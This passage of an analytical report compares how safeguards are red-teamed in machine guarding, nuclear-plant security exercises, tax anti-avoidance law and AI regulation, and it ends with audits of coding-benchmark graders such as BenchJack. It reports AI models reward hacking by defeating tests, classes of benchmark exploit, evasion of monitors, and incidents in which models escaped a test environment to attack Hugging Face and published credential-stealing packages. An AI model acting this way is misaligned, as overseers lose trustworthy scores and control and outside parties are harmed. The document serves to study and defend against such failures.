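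The respondents' answers about when this happens are more useful to a planner. Most (63.3 per cent) named troubleshooting, and about half named setting up and repair. Workers often have to watch the machine move during these jobs, and the guard gets in the way if the maker has provided no safe way to do that. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) gives the same explanation and notes that the problem affects newer machines too. Of the respondents, 45.4 per cent said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, against 14.9 per cent for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

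Production managers gain output and fitters gain time when a safeguard is defeated, so a planner who lists only careless operators would miss them. Half the respondents knew of a case in their company where a superior was aware of a defeated safeguard, and a fifth had seen the machine manufacturer's own staff defeat one, mostly during installation and test runs. Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33 per cent of machines were affected, compared with 22.9 per cent elsewhere, and they were twice as likely to report an accident caused by it. Tolerance may not be the cause, since badly designed machines might lead to both more defeats and more resigned managers.

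ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks, treats the motive to defeat them as a design problem. The third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), titles its clause on defeat "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat" and lists ways of making defeat harder later in the clause, as "additional measures". According to Görnemann, the 2013 edition had designers take some basic precautions first, then assess how strong the motive was, and add further measures only where it was strong enough to need them.

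If operators keep opening a machine's door to clear jams, the designer should first make the machine jam less or add a slow mode that is safe with the door open. Fitting a switch that responds only to its own coded counterpart makes sense only after that, because a tougher switch alone still leaves operators with jams to clear and a reason to look for another way in.

A designer can also remove the benefit of defeating a control. Someone who pulls hard enough can open a door held by an electromagnet without breaking anything. Görnemann reports that the 2013 edition therefore required a delay before the machine could run again, for example ten minutes, so that forcing the door would stop the machine for as long as repairing a broken lock would.

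A model in training can gain reward by defeating a control, and the pressure to do so is greatest when honest work can't earn that reward. If a coding task comes with a faulty test that correct code fails, every attempt that scores well has defeated the test. Developers can repair or remove these tasks, or reward the model for accurately reporting that the task can't be done. This last option is roughly what the slow mode does for the factory worker. The planner should also list the people who have something to gain. A product team may need a good benchmark score before a launch, and a company that sells a grader would prefer not to find out that it fails.

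### Routes, layer by layer

For each layer of control, the planner then lists the routes to lawful defeat and technical defeat. Broad classes are enough at this stage, because the testers will find the specific routes. The table does this for a coding agent whose work is graded by automatic tests and reviewed by a monitor.

| Layer and claim | Pressure | Class of route | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
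| **Tests, as a criterion:** code that passes does what the task asked | Training rewards a pass, whatever produced it | Lawful: the code suits the tested cases and little else | New tests by someone who has not seen the old ones |
| **Tests, as a program:** each pass comes from running the submitted code against unaltered tests | The same, and stronger on tasks too hard to solve honestly | Technical: interference with the tests or the recorded result | A second run in a clean environment, with any difference investigated |
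| **Monitor:** it flags harmful activity in time for someone to act | A flag stops the work or costs reward | Either: harmful activity goes unflagged | Known harmful cases mixed into ordinary work, with an independent count of misses |
| **Both together:** when one layer fails, the other still works | One defeat gets past everything | Shared: both layers rely on the same faulty input | A deliberate fault in that input, to see whether either layer reacts |

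People tend to leave out the last column. If a route has no entry there, it can't be tested properly, because the testers could succeed without anyone knowing.

The bottom row needs particular care, because layered controls that can fail together are much weaker than they look. Suppose the tests wrongly pass 10 per cent of bad work and the monitor overlooks 10 per cent. If the two fail independently, 1 per cent gets past both. But if half of each layer's failures come from a single shared cause, such as a mistaken task description that both rely on, 5 per cent gets past both for that reason alone. Cases where both layers happen to fail for separate reasons bring the total to about 5.3 per cent, more than five times the first estimate. A deliberate search for work that gets past both will raise the rate much further.

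Machine designers call these common cause failures. ISO gives examples of how to prevent them by combining position switches that work in different ways, so that whatever disables one is less likely to disable the other.

Testers also have to reach the inner layers of defence. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes three inspections in which mock attackers tested the security of nuclear plants. Each exercise ended as soon as the guards stopped the attack, in several cases early on, so nobody learned how well the inner defences would have worked. Industry officials thought the attackers should go on to challenge every layer, and Nuclear Regulatory Commission officials agreed the idea was worth considering. This is easy to do with software, because the plan can schedule some runs with the monitor switched off and others in which the tests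 accept everything.

### Testers and access

A developer's own staff can start at once, because they know the system and already have permission to see it. But they also tend to share the designers' assumptions, and their manager may be responsible for the control they are attacking. Outside contractors bring different habits, but they need time to learn the system, and a firm that hopes for another contract has some reason to test less aggressively.

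A public contest that pays for each successful defeat attracts many people who think differently, and the prize gives them a motive. However, the organiser can seldom show them confidential code, and if nobody claims the prize, it may simply have been too small. Automated attackers, often AI models themselves, can make thousands of attempts and start again after every repair, but somebody still has to check that the successes they record are real. For most controls, it makes sense to use automated attackers to make many attempts and people to come up with ideas that the automated attackers miss.

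With black-box access, testers see only a control's inputs and outputs. With full-source access, they can also read its code, settings and documentation. Black-box testing can be less realistic than it looks. An agent in training usually can't read its grader's code either, but it may get a great many scored attempts, and each score carries some information about the grader. The trained agent's behaviour could easily reflect more about the grader than a person could learn in a week without the source code. Kerckhoffs's rule also supports full access, and testers can extend it to an automated attacker by giving the attacker the grader's source code.

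The drawback of full access is that it reveals some flaws that no controlled party could realistically reach. Testers can record what access each finding required, so that the owner can decide which flaws to repair first.

A short test can be productive when testers have this kind of access. Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that two testers from the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks with access to OpenAI's code, internal documents and about a dozen of its staff, and found gaps in the company's monitoring of its own AI agents.

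### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The NRC has staged mock attacks on nuclear plants, called force-on-force exercises, since 1991. They provide an unusually long record of what happens when an authority tests controls this way. At first, each plant took part voluntarily, about once every eight years. In 2005 Congress required an evaluation at least every three years and told the NRC to mitigate any conflict of interest that could influence the results.

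The inspectors get nearly full-source access. They walk the site, study the number and positions of the defenders, and run drills on a model of the plant. They then write scenarios aimed at the weaknesses they suspect, with help from serving members of the US Special Operations Command. A mock force carries out the attack with simulated weapons while a separate shift of guards protects the plant.

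In 2025 the NRC held 33 exercises in 18 inspections, one of them at a nuclear fuel facility. It rated 30 exercises effective, two ineffective and one marginal, meaning that the attackers reached part of a target set but not all of it. No year from 2018 to 2025 had more than two ineffective exercises. The two in 2025 were 6 per cent of exercises, but if they happened at different sites, 11 per cent of inspections included an ineffective exercise. Planners should decide in advance which of these rates they will use.

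The early results were far worse. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, writes that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 had failed to stop the attackers. According to Lyman, the embarrassed industry pressed the NRC to end the programme. The NRC ended it that summer, but reinstated it after dissenting staff went to the press.

Even those results probably overstated the plants' security. In 2003 GAO reviewed all 80 reports from the old programme. Plants had received up to 12 months' notice, and 45 of them had used it to give their guards extra training or to add guards, barriers or defensive positions. Ten of those 45 (22 per cent) lost at least one exercise, compared with 19 of the 35 (54 per cent) that relied on the security in their official plans. The plants chose whether to reinforce, so other differences between them may explain part of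 the gap. But a plant could send the extra guards home afterwards, and the inspectors would have learned little about its security on an ordinary day.

The NRC replied that the review misrepresented the current high level of security at the plants and overlooked improvements since September 2001. That may be true of the plants in 2003, but it doesn't show that the earlier exercises were sound. In November 2000 the NRC itself had stopped letting plants add guards or barriers for the exercises.

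The US Department of Energy, which protects its own nuclear sites, also gave long notice of tests and allowed reinforcements. But it made any reinforcement a permanent part of the site's security plan, and inspectors came back to check that it was still there. An AI developer could adopt the same rule, so that any stricter monitor it adds for a test stays on afterwards.

A failed exercise can be very useful. At one nuclear plant that GAO visited for its 2006 review, some of the attackers got inside the protected area in all three scenarios. The owner told GAO that it spent another $37 million on security over the next six months, and the NRC concluded after a second inspection that the plant had defended itself adequately.

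### Testers who answer to the owner

In the old programme, the mock attackers were off-duty guards, guards from other companies' plants, and managers. GAO pointed out that they were not trained to attack and that some could have had a reason to lose. The NRC later brought in a trained adversary force.

The NRC now plans to give up much of that independence. In February 2026, its executive director for operations proposed letting plant operators write the scenarios, though the NRC would still choose the targets and lines of attack and approve the result (King, 2026, *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*). King acknowledged that people might see the plants as designing their own tests. The commissioners went further and decided that, once the current three-year cycle is over, the NRC should move to observing a single exercise that the operator conducts (Safford,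 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, defends the change in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He argues that involving operators will make the scenarios more realistic because they "know their facilities better than we do". Lyman, a long-standing critic of the agency, replies that an operator running its own exercise has too many opportunities to bias it.

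Lyman has the better argument on this point. Groom is right that the operators' knowledge is valuable, but the inspectors can already draw on it through site visits and drills, without the NRC letting the operator run the test.

The NRC is also dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective". Groom expects this to end a win-or-lose mentality, and it might, since operators who can't be marked as failing have less reason to prepare only for the exercise. But King notes that the annual report to Congress will have to change because the agency will no longer formally determine the outcome of exercises. Outsiders will therefore no longer be able to see how many exercises the defenders lost each year.

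Formally independent testers can still be undermined if the people being tested learn the details in advance. *Statement of Herbert Richardson* (2004) describes a June 2003 test at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four scenarios, but they won all four. Investigators found that two of the guards had seen the simulations shortly before the test. Both denied that this had affected their actions, but Richardson, a senior official in the Energy Department's inspectorate, called the results "tainted and unreliable". Several guards also described leaks going back to the mid-1980s, though investigators found no documents to support or refute this.

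A test leaked again at Y-12 in 2012, when the department was inspecting the guards after a security breach. Friedman (2012) investigated the leak in *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials*. According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the government had emailed the test to the site's main contractor, which passed it on to the guard company, and it reached the shift captains and their subordinates. They used it as a "training aid" and said they had not noticed the heading that identified it as a test key.

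The 2003 leak came to light because the site manager could compare the result with a prediction from the simulations. An AI developer can take the same precaution by writing down, before a test, how often it expects the attackers to succeed. If the result is surprisingly good, the developer then has reason to check whether the test tasks were in the training data.

### A scope that leaves out the likely route

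When the NRC revised its design basis threat in 2003, its threat analysts dropped certain weapons from their draft after the industry objected. The commissioners then left out two more that the analysts thought attackers could plausibly use. NRC officials told GAO that the analysts' changes came from further study of the intelligence. GAO accepted that commissioners may consider what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to stop, but criticised them for setting no explicit criteria. Limits of this kind are often sensible, but they mean that a plant that passes has shown only that it can stop attackers who lack those weapons.

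The 2026 changes narrow the exercises again. King's paper provides for a scoring system, which the industry is developing, to limit how many features of the threat one scenario can combine. The paper also removes some tactics from live testing that are hard to simulate fairly, and leaves other inspections to cover them. The reasons may be good, but real attackers can still use those tactics.

A scope that covers a coding agent's submitted code but not the system that runs the tests would leave out technical defeat almost entirely. The control's owner will often have a practical reason for this kind of exclusion, such as the cost of a separate test environment. The plan should record each exclusion, who asked for it and why, so that readers of the results know which routes nobody tried.

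### Too little time

Testers work for days or weeks, while a controlled party may have years, or a whole training run. The flaw in Denning and Sacco's short protocol went unnoticed for twelve years. When testers find nothing in two weeks, the result largely reflects how short the search was. How much searching is enough depends on what the result has to support, but the plan can at least set aside separate time for learning the system, attacking it, and attacking it again after repairs. Otherwise, learning the system takes up most of the time and the repairs go untested.

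Frequent testing helps too, because it leaves less time for defences to slip. Energy Department officials told GAO that their yearly exercises kept sites in good order because the next one was always only months away. The NRC, by contrast, had cut the exercises it leads at each inspection from three to two by 2014, and in January 2026 it cut them to one, plus an observation of an exercise run by the operator. King's staff wanted to go back to two, arguing that a single exercise can finish quickly or test only one narrow line of attack, but the commissioners kept it at one.

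## Closing lawful ways round a rule: tax law and AI law

A tester can attack a written rule just by reading it as a lawyer for the controlled party would, looking for conduct that satisfies the rule's words but frustrates its purpose. Tax advisers have done this for generations, so tax law has the longest record of how legislators respond.

If a tax applies to companies with 50 or more employees, the owner of a company with 60 can avoid it by splitting the company into two of 30. A tax on every "substantial" business would be harder to avoid this way, but an honest owner with 45 employees couldn't tell whether to pay, and different officials might give different answers. Many tax systems therefore use precise rules for ordinary business, backed by a broad standard for people who exploit the details.

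### A £5 million reward paid through gold

In September 2015 a British company wanted to reward Mr Y, its sole director and shareholder, with about £5 million. On an ordinary bonus of that size he would have owed roughly £2.25 million in income tax, at the top rate of 45 per cent. The GAAR Advisory Panel's *Opinion Notice* (2017) sets out what the company did instead:

1. It set up a trust for employees and promised to pay the trust about £5 million within ten years.
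2. It agreed to fund the purchase of about £5 million of gold for Mr Y from an outside seller.
3. Mr Y immediately sold the gold back to the seller for about £5 million.
4. He settled most of what the company owed the seller, and in return the company recorded a debt to him of about £5 million.
5. He took over the company's promise to pay the trust.

The gold was back where it started, and Mr Y had the use of about £5 million. Since 2011 the UK has taxed rewards, including loans, that reach employees through third parties such as trusts. But one provision reduces the taxable amount when an employee gives something in return for an asset. Mr Y had received £5 million of gold and promised £5 million in return, so he argued that the taxable amount was zero. The company also claimed an immediate deduction from its profits, worth about £1 million at the then 20 per cent corporation tax rate.

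The provision that Mr Y relied on had no condition excluding tax avoidance. Legislators had included one in a neighbouring provision that had nearly the same effect for assets passing in the other direction. They had added that provision late, after taxpayers asked for it.

### The British test

The general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) in the *Finance Act 2013* lets the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), cancel the benefit of a scheme even if the scheme complies with every detailed provision. It applies where a tax advantage was "the main purpose, or one of the main purposes" of an arrangement. Such an arrangement is abusive if, under the tax law concerned, entering into it or carrying it out "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".

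Under what lawyers call the "double reasonableness" test, a judge who thinks a scheme unreasonable must still allow it if a sensible person could take the opposite view. The test is meant to catch only schemes that nobody could reasonably defend.

The Act lists three things to consider, and all three counted against the gold scheme. The first is whether the results fit the principles behind the law. The panel compared the scheme with the most likely ordinary transaction, in which the company would have paid the trust and the trust would have lent Mr Y the money, and found that he would have owed tax on it. The second is whether the scheme had "contrived or abnormal steps". The scheme did, since employers don't normally pay people in gold, and employees who want gold don't normally sell it at once. The third is whether the scheme was meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. The panel concluded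 that the missing condition was a shortcoming, and thought it "inconceivable" that Parliament had expected a tax bill of zero.

### The American test

American courts had long disregarded transactions without economic substance, and Congress wrote this doctrine into the tax code in 2010. The IRS, the US tax authority, applies the statute to transactions from 31 March that year. To pass, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose apart from that tax. The gold scheme would fail both tests, because the panel found that using cash would have left Mr Y and the company in much the same position and saw no reason for the gold except tax.

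The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the test to a much larger scheme in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026). Congress had rewritten the taxation of foreign income in December 2017. By the following June, Liberty Global, a telecoms company, was exploring a mismatch between two of the new provisions. Its plan, "Project Soy", went through sixteen versions, and the company carried out the last one over four days in December 2018. The first three steps created $4.8 billion of paper earnings in a Belgian company it controlled. In the fourth, a Liberty Global affiliate sold its stake in that company to the group's British parent, and the paper earnings supported a deduction that covered the whole $2.4 billion gain. Liberty Global later sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

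Project Soy was a clear case of getting round a rule lawfully, since for the purposes of the appeal the government did not argue that it broke any detailed provision. Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps did not meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial purpose besides tax. It argued that the economic substance doctrine did not apply, because the statute confines it to transactions where it is "relevant" and because some of the steps were ordinary business choices, such as forming a corporation.

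The court ruled two to one against the company. It treated the four steps as a single transaction, because otherwise advisers could protect any scheme by including an ordinary step or two.

### Making people disclose their schemes

A broad standard does little against schemes the authority never hears about. According to Wood LLP's *The Codified Economic Substance Doctrine*, a taxpayer who fails the American test pays a penalty of 20 per cent of the disallowed benefit, or 40 per cent if they did not disclose the relevant facts.

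The UK puts the duty mainly on promoters, the people who design and sell schemes. They must notify HMRC of any scheme that has one of the listed hallmarks. The hallmarks are fairly mechanical to check, so that nobody has to decide whether a scheme is abusive, or even whether it works, before reporting it.

One hallmark, for standardised products, applies if "the main purpose" of the arrangements is a tax advantage, or if people would be unlikely to enter into them without that advantage. The seller of the gold scheme might argue that its main purpose was to reward Mr Y and that tax was secondary. The hallmark should still apply under the second condition, because only tax explains the use of gold.

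A reply of this kind succeeded in July 2026. A firm called Property118 had sold landlords a way to transfer their rental businesses to a company without refinancing their mortgages. Tax Policy Associates' *Property118's tribunal win* (2026) reports that the tribunal found that the documents were templates and that a tax advantage was one of the scheme's main benefits. But the tribunal also found that the landlords had two main purposes, tax relief and avoiding refinancing. Because tax relief was *a* main purpose but not *the* main purpose, the firm had no duty to disclose the scheme.

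The tribunal had evidence for the other purpose. Some landlords could not refinance because of problems with their buildings' cladding, and others wanted to keep cheap mortgages. Tax Policy Associates, which has criticised the scheme since 2023, argues that keeping the mortgages was how the product worked, not why people bought it. It also says the tribunal misapplied the other half of the hallmark by asking whether "at least some" landlords would have gone ahead without the tax benefits. The second criticism is stronger, because that half of the hallmark is meant to catch schemes with several purposes. The ruling does not bind other tribunals, but Property118 has started selling again.

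The same finding would not have taken the scheme outside the general anti-abuse rule, which applies when getting a tax advantage is "one of the main purposes". A drafter who had tried to invent a respectable second purpose for a scheme would have noticed the difference between the two wordings.

### Whether these rules work

Tax authorities usually win the cases that are decided. Pinsent Masons' *GAAR advisory panel backs HMRC in first independent opinion* describes an earlier gold scheme that had the same outcome as Mr Y's. Tax Policy Associates believes the Property118 ruling was HMRC's first defeat on the substance of a disclosure case.

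It is much harder to tell whether the rules deter anyone. *Tax gap widens to 6.4% of total tax liabilities* (2026), from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, gives HMRC's estimate that £59.2 billion of tax went uncollected in 2024/25. That figure includes mistakes, fraud and unpaid bills as well as avoidance. The uncollected share of tax reportedly rose from 6 to 6.4 per cent, but HMRC had just revised the earlier year's figure up from 5.3 per cent, a bigger change than the rise.

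Promoters went on selling schemes after the GAAR Advisory Panel condemned the gold schemes. The panel's *Opinion Notice* (2026) concerns one that ran from 2019 to 2023. A payroll company employed temporary workers, including nurses and social workers. It paid them about the minimum wage with tax deducted, and another company paid them a larger sum with no tax deducted. Over ten months, clients paid £55,184 for one worker's labour. The worker received £44,335, of which £34,015 was untaxed. Intermediaries kept £8,881, and the state received £1,667.

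As a rough comparison, if an honest payroll company had charged £1,000, and income tax and national insurance had taken 30 per cent of the rest, the state would have received about £14,600 more. Under the scheme, the intermediaries took more than half of that £14,600 and the worker got the remainder. The intermediaries had their fees long before the panel found the scheme unreasonable in July 2026. The panel gave that opinion under a 2017 law that penalises people who enable abusive schemes, which at least targets those who profit most.

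### The objection about discretion

Allison Eid, the dissenting judge in Liberty Global, wrote that the majority was handing the government "a blank check" to cancel transactions it does not like. Her argument has some force, because Congress often invites people to act for tax reasons, for example by offering energy credits or letting a business choose how the tax code classifies it. If a court can withdraw a benefit because Congress did not intend that use of it, taxpayers cannot rely on the text. Eid would apply the doctrine only where the wording of a tax provision depends on economic reality, as "loss" and "interest" do.

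In August the full Tenth Circuit refused to rehear the case (*Liberty Global v. United States*, 2026). Eid and two of the other eleven judges dissented, and she pointed out that the US Tax Court had recently treated relevance as a separate question. The law firm Davis Polk also complains that the April ruling gives no meaningful guidance. The majority answers that courts have applied the doctrine for decades to schemes that comply with the letter of the code, and that Congress can exempt a transaction whenever it wants. Eid's approach would be more predictable, but under it the doctrine probably wouldn't have applied to Project Soy.

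Britain had the same argument before its rule passed. Hatjantonas (2012) doubted that the double reasonableness wording would keep the rule narrow and warned of a drift towards something more intrusive. The main reply is that HMRC's adjustments have no effect until it has gone through a process that can include a reference to the independent panel. The panel's opinions are not binding, but courts must take into account the guidance it has approved (HMRC, 2020). A taxpayer can also point to an established practice that HMRC had accepted. The standard is still imprecise, but the official seeking the tax is not the only person applying it. The American doctrine has no comparable panel, so Eid's objection is stronger there.

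### Looking for loopholes before taxpayers find them

The British guidance includes worked examples of abusive schemes. One described paying employees through platinum sponge, and the panel used it to judge the gold scheme. But the gold scheme relied on a gap that remained after much debate and many amendments in Parliament, so careful reading by people who want a law to work is evidently not enough to find every gap.

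Closing a gap late has risks. When the US Treasury learned of the mismatch behind Project Soy, it issued a regulation that applied retroactively from the start of 2018. A district court struck down the regulation because the Treasury had skipped the required public consultation. But the government then won the case on the general doctrine.

Researchers have tried to automate the search for ways round tax rules. Hemberg and colleagues, in *Detecting tax evasion* (2016), let simulated tax schemes and audit policies evolve against each other. The two went through cycles, with new schemes appearing as the audits caught up with old ones. In 2022, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme proposed Shelter Check, an AI system that would search proposed tax laws for avoidance strategies before they took effect.

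Language models can now find loopholes in regulations. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Wei Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, to pursue goals in simulated settings governed by real past regulations. Although nobody told it to look for loopholes, it rediscovered 61.25 per cent of the known ones. It also found new ones, and when the researchers patched the rules, it adapted its strategies to the new wording. The model may have remembered some of the known loopholes, since people have written about them at length, but memory doesn't easily explain how it adapted to the patches.

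A drafter can run the same kind of search on a bill before publishing it. Taxpayers will have similar tools once the bill is public, so the drafter's main advantage is searching first. The drafter can also include the general standard in the search, to see which schemes would get past both the bill and the standard.

### Reading AI law as a regulated company would

A company's lawyer would want to know the least that satisfies each duty, and who decides when the words are unclear.

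Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" (roughly the most capable ones) to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The article has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026.

A short, carefully documented test by friendly testers might be enough to satisfy those words. The article sets no minimum length, does not require independent testers and has no pass mark. It also refers to testing "the model", so a company could attack its model thoroughly and never attack the monitor that watches it.

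The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, closes part of this gap. Signatories promise safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and must report evaluation results for the model "fully elicited", meaning after testers have tried to bring out everything it can do. "Sufficiently" is vague, but the Commission enforces the Act, so a company that interprets the word in its own favour takes a risk. The code also has a provision similar to the tax rules, though more modest. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the code calls for "purposive interpretation" because the technology moves so quickly. But the code is voluntary and doesn't bind the courts.

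California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover internal use, including risks from "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The law leaves the content largely to the developer, so the easiest way to comply is to promise little. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by Gallagher of the Midas Project, which campaigns on such commitments, says that Anthropic did this by publishing a separate, thinner framework for the new law and keeping its more detailed policy voluntary. The policy analyst Dean Ball sees the law's flexibility as arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to set good standards. A company that had to turn every voluntary promise into a legal duty might also make fewer promises.

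SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", including cases where a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". But the deception counts only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The evaluation exception makes sense because developers would otherwise have to report every successful test. The phrase about risk leaves a larger gap. Vague wording in tax law worries taxpayers because a court may later interpret it against them. Under the AI law, the developer interprets the wording first, and if it decides that the risk did not materially increase, the state may never learn of the event. The Institute for Law & AI therefore recommends requiring developers to report a list of observable events, such as a model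 circumventing its developer's controls, whether or not harm followed. California's governor has ordered state agencies to recommend a new definition.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles California's law and also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

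### Does the EU's research exemption cover a test that gets out?

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal security evaluation got out of their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the Commission's AI Office, but it is less certain that OpenAI had to.

Article 2 of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they reach the market. A company can argue that an internal evaluation is testing, and that the model mainly responsible was, in OpenAI's words, "not intended for public release". On this view, the exclusion still applies when a test goes badly.

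Under the same article, the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and another company's live servers are real-world conditions. OpenAI could reply that the Act defines such testing as trying out a system "for its intended purpose", and that the intrusion was not the system's intended purpose. A stronger argument against the exclusion is that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, before the intrusion reached Hugging Face's systems. The Institute for Law & AI argues that this release probably brought the incident within the Act, and that a report on the incident would have to cover the internal model too.

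That argument is available only because a released model happened to be involved. If a similar intrusion involved only internal models, the company would have the stronger reading of the text. The Institute suggests extending the reporting duty to internal models whose use has a substantial and foreseeable effect in the EU.

### What counts as a "serious incident"?

Even where the Act applies, providers must report only "serious incidents". The definition lists death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems with a particular use, such as medical software, and did not adapt it when they added the rules on general-purpose models.

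A company that wants to report as little as possible can easily read this list narrowly. "Property" seems to mean physical things, so breaking into a computer would not count as harming it. "Irreversible" would exclude an attack on a power grid if the operator restored service from backups. The company can also argue that the Act contains an explicit definition, and that it should not risk a fine for failing to guess at a wider definition.

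The Commission reads the term more widely. Its guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, such as "cyberattacks", and the Code of Practice requires signatories to report a breach that their model led to "directly or indirectly". The Institute for Law & AI supports this reading, because the duty exists so that regulators learn about dangers they can't see for themselves, and the EU's highest court interprets laws in light of their objectives. However, neither the guidelines nor the code is binding.

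The Commission's view is convincing as a reading of the law's purpose but a stretch as a reading of the definition, and companies have already had to choose which reading to follow. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report the incident, and legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. Amending the definition to explicitly include attacks by a model would settle the question more safely than waiting for a court to agree with the Commission.

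### A company's own words

Company safety frameworks have the same problem with wording, and the companies write the rules that bind them. According to Gallagher, the framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, barred the release of any model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a particular test. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, explaining that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49 per cent. One score just under the limit does not prove that xAI was aiming for it, but it is what one would expect if it were.

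The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was about a vaguer passage. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" in cybersecurity. Critics said this rating required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

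Gallagher reports that OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. This is somewhat reasonable, because a model that needs constant direction has fewer chances to pursue its own aims. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the passage and found no ambiguity.

The critics have the better case even if the passage was unclear. OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, so nobody could check whether the model fell outside the requirement. Under the emissions rules, a carmaker that claims an exception to the ban on defeat devices has to prove that it applies. In contract law, courts similarly read an unclear term against the party that wrote it. If OpenAI's framework had worked that way, the company would have had to add the safeguards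 or openly change the framework before releasing the model.

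## Testing automatic graders and repairing them

A verifier accepts whatever passes its checks. Benchmarks and training runs use thousands of verifiers, too many for people to attack by hand, so in 2026 several research teams automated both the attacks and the repairs.

### From finished work to a score

A typical coding task has an instruction in plain English, a container (a sealed-off working copy of a computer system), a set of tests, and a correct reference solution. The agent works in the container until it stops. The tests then run, and the verifier turns their results into a score, often 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

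If the tests accept bad work during an evaluation, the model looks more capable than it is. During training the same error does more damage, because the model learns to repeat the bad work.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) looked for such errors in 5,016 records of agents' work that developers had used to train an open coding model. The developers had kept each record because its fix passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the fixes alongside the reference solutions, and 19.4 per cent gave a different answer on a case that the task description mentioned. Many of the differences were harmless, such as results in a different order. A language model classified 6.9 per cent of the 873 fixes as wrong, and further reviews by models put the figure between 6.4 and 10.5 per cent. No person checked these verdicts. One of the wrong fixes removed security checks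 from a login service.

Tests can also reject good work. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used set of 89 tasks that agents carry out through a command line. They found that 28 needed repair, although people and models had reviewed the benchmark and tried to exploit it before its release. In one task, the tests required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instruction never mentioned. After the repairs, some agents' scores rose by more than 10 percentage points, while the two weakest agents' scores fell.

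### BenchJack

The benchmark auditor that Wang and colleagues released in May 2026 is called BenchJack. It drives a coding agent through three stages:

1. It maps the benchmark, including how the scoring works and where anything an agent produces reaches the grader.
2. It searches the benchmark for eight classes of flaw, which the researchers drew from past incidents of reward hacking.
3. It builds an exploit and runs it, because a high score is easier to verify than an argument that a flaw exists.

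The exploit has to follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model under test. Otherwise it would show only that the person running the benchmark can cheat.

Wang and colleagues also turned the eight classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers. The table pairs each class with one of the checks.

| Class of flaw | A check from the list |
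|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share a workspace | Run the grader outside the agent's container |
| The agent can reach the answers | Keep reference answers out of the agent's files |
| The grader runs the agent's text as code | Read the text strictly as data |
| A judge model may take an answer for an instruction | Mark off the agent's text clearly |
| The grader matches text too loosely | Try wrong answers that should not match |
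| The scoring logic tests less than the task requires | Submit empty answers and see whether any score |
| The grader trusts a result that the agent could have written | Verify the grading scripts before they run |
| The agent has permissions it does not need | Grant only what the task requires |

The empty submission is the cheapest of these checks, and any task that gives it points has a flaw.

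BenchJack audited ten popular benchmarks, found 219 distinct flaws, and achieved near-perfect scores on nine without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit worked on only some of the tasks because they differ so much from one another. Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The near-perfect scores came from flaws that affected every task, most often a shared workspace or misplaced trust in the agent's output.

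These results do not mean that the published scores on those benchmarks are fake. BenchJack reads the grader's code and is instructed to cheat, whereas most models under test are given neither the code nor such instructions. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often 13 models took shortcuts without being asked to. The rates ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base model but had much less training on rewards, took shortcuts at a rate of 0.6 per cent. That fits the idea that training on rewards teaches models to exploit graders, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Simple changes, such as removing the grader's private files from the agent's reach, cut the rate of exploits by 87.7 per cent without lowering the models' task completion rate.

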